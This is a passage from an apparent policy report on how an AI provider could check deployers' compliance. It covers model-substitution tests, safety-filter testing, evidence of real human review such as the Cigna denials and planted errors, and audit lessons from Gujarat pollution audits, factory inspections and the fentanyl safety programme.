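The city's own enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same difficulty. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited its work in December 2025. According to his announcement, republished by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled to identify violations, especially where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted a bias audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's compliance reviews.

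*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one. The gap suggests that the agency could have learned much more by looking harder. But the 17 instances are only potential non-compliance, because a missing notice leaves auditors as uncertain as any other visitor to the website.

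The agency also did little proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It relied instead on complaints from applicants, who often don't know that software screened them. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

A small change to the duty would make outside tests far more useful. The city could require every employer to publish either an audit summary or a statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that published neither would be in violation, and testers could discover this with a web search. Some employers would falsely deny using a covered tool, but that is riskier than publishing nothing because one former recruiter can contradict the denial. A provider could ask its deployers for the same kind of public disclosure for any duty that depends on how they use the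 model.

### Checking which model a host serves

FoloToy claims to run GPT-5.1, and statistics can sometimes show whether a product runs the model its seller names. The same question arises with companies that host models for others, since they can save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one. The substitute may refuse fewer harmful requests than the model the provider tested.

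A single answer rarely shows whether a host is running the genuine model, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends identical prompts to the genuine model and to the host, collects many answers from each, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

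Suppose a tester sends the prompt "Name a colour" 100 times to each model. The genuine model answers "blue" 70 times and the host's model 50 times. If both were the same model, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one comparison in 100, so the tester can be fairly confident that they differ. With only ten answers from each, a difference of seven to five could easily arise by chance.

Longer answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so the tester needs a measure of how similar two texts are. One way to run the test is as follows:

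1. Calculate the average similarity between two answers from the same source, and between two answers from different sources. If the host serves the genuine model, the two averages should be about equal.
2. Pool all the answers, relabel them at random as "genuine" or "host", and calculate the gap between the averages again. Repeat this a thousand times.
3. Conclude that the models differ if the real gap is larger than 95 per cent of the gaps from random labels.

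To help others develop stronger tests, Gao and colleagues released a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied their test to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It covered three resellers, eight model configurations and four sets of questions. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. A separate method, which identifies a model from its characteristic responses, gave broadly similar results. This matters because, at the study's 5 per cent threshold, 32 comparisons would produce one or two false alarms even if every reseller were honest.

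A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test covers only the questions the tester asked. According to the study, a pass should not be treated as a certificate that the host serves the model faithfully.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its Kimi models, runs checks of this kind in public. Many companies host Kimi, and some customers complained that the model performed worse than advertised. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traces many of these cases to misused decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Moonshot began enforcing the right values on its own service, and later found widespread differences between that service and other companies' services.

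The first version of the check focused on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or send an email. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how the check replays a fixed set of prompts at the host and compares when the model calls a tool, and with what content, against a record from Moonshot's own service. In the November 2025 results published in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster one made 1,984, so some variation is normal. The same model hosted by Fireworks, an American company, made 1,703, or 13 per cent fewer than the standard service, although every call was in the correct format.

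A difference like this does not show that a host is cheating, because an honest host could fail the check by using an old chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer writing for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, tried to reproduce Moonshot's results and ended up recommending newer versions of Kimi's template.

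The 2026 version has six parts, including tests of image handling, long answers and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before release, and plans a public leaderboard to embarrass hosts that don't. It has little other leverage over a company that has downloaded the model and has no obligations to it.

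### Applying these tests to safety filters

Both approaches compare a host with a known original, but safety filters usually have none. Two banks may build help chats on the same model with different instructions, and their answers will differ even if both banks meet every condition. A test for equality would fail both. For filters, the tester has to ask whether the product stops at least a given share of forbidden requests. The betting method described under theory can check this kind of claim.

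A filter that the provider prescribes in detail is an exception, because the provider could run a reference copy with the filter switched on and compare its refusals with those of the deployed product. *Real Money, Fake Models* is a partial precedent, since two of its four question sets consist of harmful requests.

The choice of prompts matters much more when testing whether a filter is running than when testing which model is running. A compressed model gives slightly different answers from the original to almost everything, so ordinary questions will eventually reveal the compression. A missing filter changes the answers only when somebody asks for something forbidden, so ordinary questions won't reveal that it is missing.

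Testers who send forbidden requests may still not detect a missing filter, because the model refuses many of these requests by itself. Suppose the model refuses 95 per cent of them and a working filter stops 90 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 requests, about five get through without the filter and, on average, half of one with it, so a tester can usually tell whether the filter is there. If a newer model refuses 99.5 per cent, only one request in 200 gets through without a filter, and the tester needs to send about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one get through. As models get better at refusing, outside tests reveal less about whether deployers have installed the filters they promised.

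Antivirus makers solved a similar problem by agreeing on a harmless test file that all their programs treat as a virus. A provider could likewise choose a meaningless phrase that the model would answer normally but that every required filter must block. A tester who sent the phrase and got an answer would know that no required filter was working. Testers would not have to send forbidden requests, which they may be reluctant to do from their own accounts. However, a dishonest deployer could block that phrase and nothing else, so the test would mainly catch deployers that had forgotten the filter or switched it off by mistake.

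### What outside testers miss

A test only covers the product as it was that day. Deployers change the instructions they give the model, providers replace models, and a toy that passed in October may behave differently after an update in December. The only remedy is to repeat the test, which automation makes practical for chatbots on websites. Toys take longer to test because a person has to talk to them.

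A product may also differ by location. The EU has required chatbots to be recognisable as AI since August 2026, so a company might show a notice to visitors in Paris and omit it for visitors in Chicago. A tester in either city would describe the local version accurately but would be wrong to assume that the other city gets the same one.

A company that can recognise testers can also treat them better than its customers. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI company can spot a tester who sends thousands of provocative requests from one account at a steady pace. A host can also recognise prompts that a tester has published, as Moonshot has done with some of its checks. To avoid detection, testers can use several accounts, mix in dull questions and keep some prompts secret, but buying a toy from an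 ordinary shop, as a parent would, is better protection than any of these.

A test that finds a failure rarely identifies the cause. Kumma's answers could have come from a missing filter, a badly tuned one or instructions that encouraged the model to talk. A provider deciding whether to suspend the customer would want to know which, and would have to look at the customer's traffic or ask the customer.

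Many of the highest-stakes products are not sold to the public. A tester can reach the tool a bank uses to score loans, or the one an insurer uses to assess claims, only by applying for a loan or making a claim. Testers who invent an income for a loan application could be committing fraud, and if they apply honestly, they learn the decision and perhaps see a notice about AI, but they don't find out whether anyone at the bank read the file.

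## Reviewers' records: did a person really check?

An applicant can't see whether anyone at the bank read the file, but the bank's records may contain some evidence. They usually show who approved a decision and when. It is harder to tell from them whether that person reviewed the file before approving it.

### Five signs of a real review

Anthropic's rule requires a qualified person to review the output meaningfully. An auditor has to check this from the traces a review leaves. A review is probably meaningful if the reviewer is qualified, spends enough time on the case, opens the underlying documents, has the authority to overrule the recommendation, and sometimes does so. Each of these signs can mislead on its own.

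A professional licence is easy to check, and expertise does help reviewers catch an AI's errors, but even experts miss many. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 per cent of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 19.8 per cent. When it was right, both groups scored about 80 per cent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a stronger effect of training, with the odds of automation bias (following the machine uncritically) about 90 per cent lower among more senior trainees, but it tested only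 20 people, on written case descriptions.

The time a reviewer spends on a case is useful evidence mainly when it is very short, since nobody reads a ten-page loan application in three seconds. A long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Forcing people to slow down may not make them more accurate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that people searching images for rare targets still missed them too often when they had to wait before answering. Reviewers can also speed up without becoming less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed an AI agent's assumptions and its task's requirements. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

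A log can show which documents a reviewer opened, but not whether the reviewer read them. In the earlier example of two recruiters who ask Claude for the same summaries of CVs, a log would show which of them then opened the CVs themselves.

A company can write authority to overrule the AI into a reviewer's job description without granting it in practice. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists among common mistaken assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. An auditor learns more than the job description shows by checking whether reviewers' decisions stood when they disagreed with the AI, and whether disagreeing took much more paperwork than agreeing.

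The share of recommendations that reviewers change depends on the AI as well as on the reviewers, so it can mislead as a measure of the reviewers' work, despite the appeal of a single number. Two hypothetical lenders illustrate this.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that are wrong | 2% | 9% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 90% | 20% |
| All recommendations that reviewers change | 1.8% | 1.8% |
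| Wrong recommendations that get through | 0.2% | 7.2% |

An auditor who saw only the third row could not tell which lender had the attentive reviewers.

A high rate of changes doesn't prove good review either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's account of the work, participants largely ignored the advice, so their records would have shown independent decisions. But they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so they did not filter out the bad advice by deciding independently.

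The rate can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. An audit in the tool's first month could have given a very different result from one a year later.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Records kept by the American health insurer Cigna suggest that a doctor's signature can be weak evidence that the doctor checked a claim. Cigna used software, much simpler than a language model, to compare claims with a list called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it to one of Cigna's doctors to approve the denial. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical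 grounds.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

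Patients could not have known this. When Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test, he received a letter signed by a Cigna doctor who was qualified and, on paper, responsible for the decision. The doctors' monthly case counts came from a spreadsheet Cigna used to track their productivity. A company that expected an audit might not keep such a spreadsheet, so a provider that wants this evidence would have to require deployers to record it.

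Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

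Comparing two codes with a policy doesn't take long, as Cigna says, but the software had already done that. A doctor adds most by noticing something the codes leave out, which is hard to do without the patient's file.

Cigna also set target times for other reviews. Its dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a later article by the same news organisations, republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some Cigna doctors complained that they could not do these cases well in that time. Where such a target exists, an average of four minutes may reflect the target more than the difficulty of the cases.

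Appeals can provide evidence from outside the company. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of van Terheyden's test, but an independent doctor then found that the test had been necessary. ProPublica later quoted a congressional letter to Cigna, which said that about 80 per cent of appeals against refusals to approve treatment in advance had succeeded. Those refusals were not PxDx denials, but the letter suggested that if appeals against PxDx denials went similarly, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The success rate of appeals can't show what share of all PxDx denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal one, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

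Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge dismissed their claim that Cigna owed them benefits, but some of them can still argue that Cigna failed in its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law.

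By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under its proposed schedule, the two sides would file arguments until March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 2027. The two sides still dispute whether the 1.2-second figure is right, more than three years after it became public.

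### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can measure what reviewers miss. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free suggestions and others suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they were qualified and free to ignore the AI.

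A warning can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A lender could add a similar warning, but its reviewers might then stop reading files marked green.

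Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. Participants often missed the subtle defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks and others misread evidence of the defect, but a log of their activity would still have recorded plenty of checking.

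The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. A bank's experienced loan officers may therefore do better than most experiments suggest, though a backlog of 500 files could make them do worse. The auditor has to test them under their normal working conditions.

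In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers argued that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. They had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

### Fictitious threats in real baggage

Airports already test human reviewers during normal work. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. The airport records the share of planted threats that each screener finds. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

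*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports on a European airport where screeners found 88 per cent of the planted threats. This figure is a good measure of how well they detect real threats only if the planted ones look like them. For the study, 51 screeners rated 600 of the planted images, and 34 per cent were unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it.

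If the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, their detection rate on the rest would have been about 82 per cent. They could also improve their scores by learning to spot fakes instead of weapons. Of the images projected onto bags, 8 per cent were unrealistic, compared with 65 per cent of those projected onto loose items in a tray.

Planted threats may also make people more attentive. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, only 10 per cent of which contained a T. They added 50 test screens with feedback, either in one batch or scattered among the others. Both versions helped students find more of the real Ts without noticeably more false alarms. The students also took slightly longer to decide that a screen had no T (2.99 seconds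 instead of 2.76).

The benefit was narrow. When students looked for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the test screens. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew their eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the screen. A further experiment suggested that the tests helped by making targets seem more common, not just by giving feedback. Reading loan files is very different from searching for letters, but if every planted error is a misread income, reviewers may get better at spotting misread incomes and little else.

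### Planting errors in a lender's queue

Suppose ten reviewers at a lender check 5,000 AI recommendations a month, spending six minutes on each. An auditor adds 200 fictitious applications, 100 with a wrong recommendation and 100 with a right one. In one file, the AI has mistaken a monthly income for an annual one and recommends refusal. In another, it has counted a debt that the applicant has already repaid, as an attached letter shows. The auditor includes right recommendations because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

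At the end of the month, the reviewers have reversed 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and one of the 100 right ones. They have also reversed 4 per cent of the real recommendations. The auditor can now work out roughly what that 4 per cent means:

1. Unnecessary reversals make up about 1 percentage point, which leaves 3 points for real errors that the reviewers caught.
2. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, so the AI is wrong in about 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 per cent, of real cases.
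3. That makes 250 wrong recommendations a month, of which the reviewers catch 150 and let 100 through.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers catch fewer real errors than the calculation assumes, and more than 100 get through. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. If the reviewers had reversed three of the planted right recommendations instead of one, the AI's estimated error rate would have fallen from 5 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The auditor should therefore plant many more right recommendations, which is easy because old files can supply them.

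If the team catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the usual confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 50 to 70 per cent. A reviewer who catches six of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, so the lender would need about a year of results before judging individual reviewers.

Reviewing the 200 extra files takes 20 hours a month. If each convincing error takes half an hour to write, the total comes to 70 hours, on top of the 500 that reviewers spend on real applications. Reusing errors would save money, but reviewers talk to each other and would soon recognise them.

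HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of credit decisions that human judgement is especially important in ambiguous cases. These cases are hard to plant because two good loan officers may disagree about them, which leaves the auditor with no right answer to score against. Matched pairs can solve part of this problem. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people received neutral or biased AI suggestions and chose among equally qualified candidates whose names or affiliations signalled their race. A lender could similarly plant two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Both should get the same decision, even if it isn't obvious which decision is right.

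### Protecting applicants and the answer key

A missed error on a fictitious application harms no real applicant, provided the lender's software stops the file before it triggers a credit check or a payment. The auditor could instead alter the recommendation on a real application and restore it after the review, which would be more realistic but riskier. If reviewers missed 40 errors a month and the system failed to restore one in a thousand of them, the lender would wrongly decide a real person's application about once every two years. In a hospital, a planted wrong dose that reached a patient could be fatal, so test cases should use fictitious patients.

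Whoever holds the answer key can ruin the test by leaking it. A manager whose bonus depends on the results has a reason to tell reviewers which files to read carefully. The lender's compliance department is more independent of the reviewers, but a provider that relied on its results would still be trusting the lender. Anthropic could hold the key itself, but it has no access to the lender's queue, so it would need the lender to report each reviewer's decision.

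An outside auditor is probably the best choice, although someone at the lender may have to know which files are fake to stop them from going further. Before the test, the auditor could give the lender a hash of the answer key, the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses for software. The lender could use it afterwards to confirm that the auditor had not changed the answers, but the hash would not prevent a leak.

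Reviewers' timing records could help to show whether they know which files were planted to test them. If they spend twelve minutes on each planted file and forty seconds on comparable real ones, they probably do.

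## What supply-chain audits and certificates show

An outside auditor can keep the answer key away from a lender's managers, but a lender that hires and pays the auditor can replace one who reports too many missed errors. Clothing brands, drug makers and card networks have dealt with this problem for years, because each depends on thousands of other companies or professionals to apply safeguards it cannot see. Their audits tend to fail for the same four reasons: the audited company pays the auditor, it knows when the visit will happen, the auditor checks documents instead of what the company actually does, and the audit covers only the first company in the chain.

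### When the audited company pays

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order has required the state's high-polluting plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Until 2015, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules for auditors appeared strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

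*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. For two years, about half of them followed new rules:

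1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The study calls these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

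Near the end, the team also ran backchecks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new scheme.

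Plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the project, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average effect also depends on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

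Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate audit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. Deterrence depends on a serious threat of this kind, so a model provider that can only cut customers off should expect a weaker response.

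The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. They expect each change to depend on the others. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor for a clean report, and a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor more work if assignment weren't random.

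Gujarat has since adopted only part of the package. In 2015 it introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state, with software choosing the auditors. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the study, reports that four years later the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks. Its officials scrutinised the audit reports instead. The experiment had not tested this combination, which lacks the check that shows whether an auditor took the measurements. Officials gave no reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

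India extended random assignment to the whole country in its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when the two conflict, and the rules do not require anyone to publish audit reports. On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the scheme.

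Factory inspections suggest that payment affects what auditors report even when the audited company has less say in choosing the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors checked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit. The table shows how the number reported varied, after adjusting for differences between factories and for other features of the audit.

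| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member has taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more per audit, which may be chance |

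These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat, possibly because the buyer, not the factory, nearly always decided who would pay, so a factory could not easily look for a lenient auditor. If so, the power to choose the auditor may distort reports more than the payment does. But the two studies also measured different things. Nobody rechecked the factories, so Short and colleagues could count only the violations that inspectors reported, not those the inspectors missed.

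The table also suggests some easy improvements a model provider could try, such as rotating individual auditors and asking about their training. According to Short and colleagues, managers at auditing firms mostly chose teams by language, availability and minimum training, and few of their clients tried to influence the choice.

A central pool would cost more, but it is affordable. In the earlier deterrence example, a provider needed 320 audits a year, at $5,000 each, to keep 2,000 deployers compliant. Rechecking a fifth of those audits adds 64 visits and brings the total to $1.92 million a year, or $960 per deployer. The provider could collect this with its access fees, scaled to each customer's spending so that small firms pay less. If an independent body held the money and assigned the auditors, the provider would gain nothing by quietly cutting the number of audits.

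### When the visit is expected

In 2012, auditors certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Short and colleagues describe both as clear violations of the standard.

A manager who knows the date of an inspection can unlock the doors that morning. Bars on windows are much harder to hide, so a surprise visit would not have helped unless the auditor also checked the windows and reported the bars.

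Unannounced factory audits found only 0.2 more violations on average than audits announced several weeks ahead, which is little evidence that surprise alone makes a big difference. Some violations, such as a missing exit, can't be fixed in that time. Surprise probably matters more for software, because a deployer can switch on a filter in a minute and switch it off when the auditor leaves. It can also tell its reviewers to slow down for a week.

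The surprise backchecks in Gujarat were aimed mainly at the auditors. Plants under both sets of rules knew in advance when their auditor would come, but neither the plant nor the auditor knew whether a backcheck would follow. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, a team that invents the results of all 15 of its yearly audits has only a 3.5 per cent chance of getting through the year without one. A provider could therefore let deployers schedule the main audit, which is easier for everyone, and make a smaller number of surprise visits afterwards.

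Linking auditors' pay to these rechecks can be unfair to honest auditors. If a deployer runs its filter only for the scheduled audit, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works, then lose a bonus when a surprise visit finds it switched off. This risk would give honest auditors a useful incentive to ask for last month's logs as well as a demonstration. But the scheme should also let them show that the deployer changed something after they left.

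Continuous measurement avoids the problem of timing. J-PAL reports that Gujarat has installed devices in factory chimneys that send live readings of particle emissions. In Surat, factories that also joined a market for pollution permits cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with those under ordinary regulation. Both groups had the devices, so this result shows the effect of the market, not of the monitoring. But a permit market needs a trustworthy measure of each factory's emissions, which the live readings supplied.

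Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require shops to follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and the banks that handle the shops' card payments pass the requirement on. The networks sort shops into levels, mainly by number of transactions. The largest shops generally need a yearly on-site assessment and a formal report, but a yearly assessment can show little about security during the rest of the year. Most small shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves. The networks thus focus inspections where a single failure would expose the most cards, and rely on self-certification for the great majority of shops.

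Even the on-site assessment leaves long gaps between checks. The American retailer Target said it had passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began taking the details of tens of millions of cards from its tills. The certificate alone doesn't show whether it was accurate in September but out of date by November, whether the assessor missed something, or whether Target met every requirement but the measures did not work well enough.

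Volume is also a poor guide to risk for many uses of AI. A clinic that asks a model for forty dosage recommendations a day would count as a much smaller customer than a shop that generates a million product descriptions. A provider that copied the card networks' levels would need to sort deployers first by what they use the model for, then by size.

### When documents stand in for practice

Companies often check a safeguard by asking people whether they know the rule. The American programme for fast-acting fentanyl shows how misleading the answers can be. These products, absorbed through the mouth or nose, are approved only for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people already used to strong opioids. The dose can be fatal to anyone else.

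The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires the manufacturers to run a safety programme, fully in place since March 2012. Doctors and pharmacists must complete training, and patients must sign an agreement about the risks. The manufacturers are in a similar position to a model provider, because the programme's success depends on doctors they do not employ and cannot watch.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA program may have failed to prevent inappropriate opioid use* (2019) reports that when the manufacturers ran a survey after a year, 87 per cent of prescribers, 86 per cent of pharmacists and 91 per cent of patients knew that the products were unsuitable for people without opioid tolerance. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that 11.6 per cent of prescribers answered incorrectly, and later surveys found similar levels of misunderstanding.

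Insurance claims, by contrast, showed that five years into the programme, between 34.6 and 55.4 per cent of patients prescribed these products had no opioid tolerance. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. The manufacturers had commissioned both the surveys and the claims analyses, so the difference doesn't come from comparing optimistic industry data with independent data.

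The survey answers may all have been honest. A doctor can know the rule, answer the question correctly and still prescribe the drug for a patient with severe back pain. People who answer a survey may also be more careful than those who ignore it. The surveys measured knowledge, but the programme was meant to change prescriptions. Similarly, an employer's certificate that its recruiters have completed a course on reviewing AI rankings doesn't show how they review those rankings in practice.

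Claims data are also imperfect, because they would miss a patient who built up tolerance on drugs that the insurer didn't pay for, which could make doctors look more careless than they are. A later study checked this for a broader group of opioids that require prior tolerance, by adding patients' health records to their claims. ConsultantLive reports that the records showed tolerance missing from the claims in only 4 per cent of cases, so claims seem to be a fairly good guide to whether patients had tolerance.

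Good evidence led to little action. Rollman and colleagues worked from thousands of FDA documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so the FDA already had the troubling figures. Yet Drug Topics' *Between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients prescribed TIRF were opioid-intolerant* quotes the study as finding "few substantive changes" to the programme over the five years. A provider that collects audit reports should decide beforehand which results will lead to a warning, a recheck or a suspension, or it too may collect evidence without acting on it.

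Reminders seem to be a weak response. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl* describes an attempt in Spain's Valencia region to reduce unsuitable prescriptions of the same kind of drug with two medication reviews and a warning letter. These measures had a modest effect that soon faded.

The claims were useful because pharmacies and insurers create them to get paid, whether or not anyone is checking the safety rule. Deployers have similar records. Suppose the lender from the planted-error example reports 500 hours of review a month, which is enough work for more than three full-time employees. If the payroll shows only one loan officer, the report can't be right. An auditor could also compare an employer's review log with the times its email system sent rejections. A fake review log is easy to write but much harder to match to the payroll, the email server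 and the building's entry records.

### When the audit stops at the first company

A brand can inspect a factory thoroughly and learn nothing about the workshop that takes the factory's overflow orders. In the data that Short and colleagues studied, the brands nearly always chose which suppliers to audit, so auditors were unlikely to visit a workshop the brands had never heard of. The employer that uses a software firm's ranking tool is in a similar position to the workshop, because it has no account with Anthropic.

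The fentanyl programme reaches much further down the chain, requiring prescribers, distributors, pharmacies and patients to enrol. Distributors must agree to ship only to enrolled pharmacies, so a pharmacy outside the programme should have none of the drug to sell. Manufacturers do not need to find and inspect every pharmacy to enforce enrolment, because each distributor has to check its own customers.

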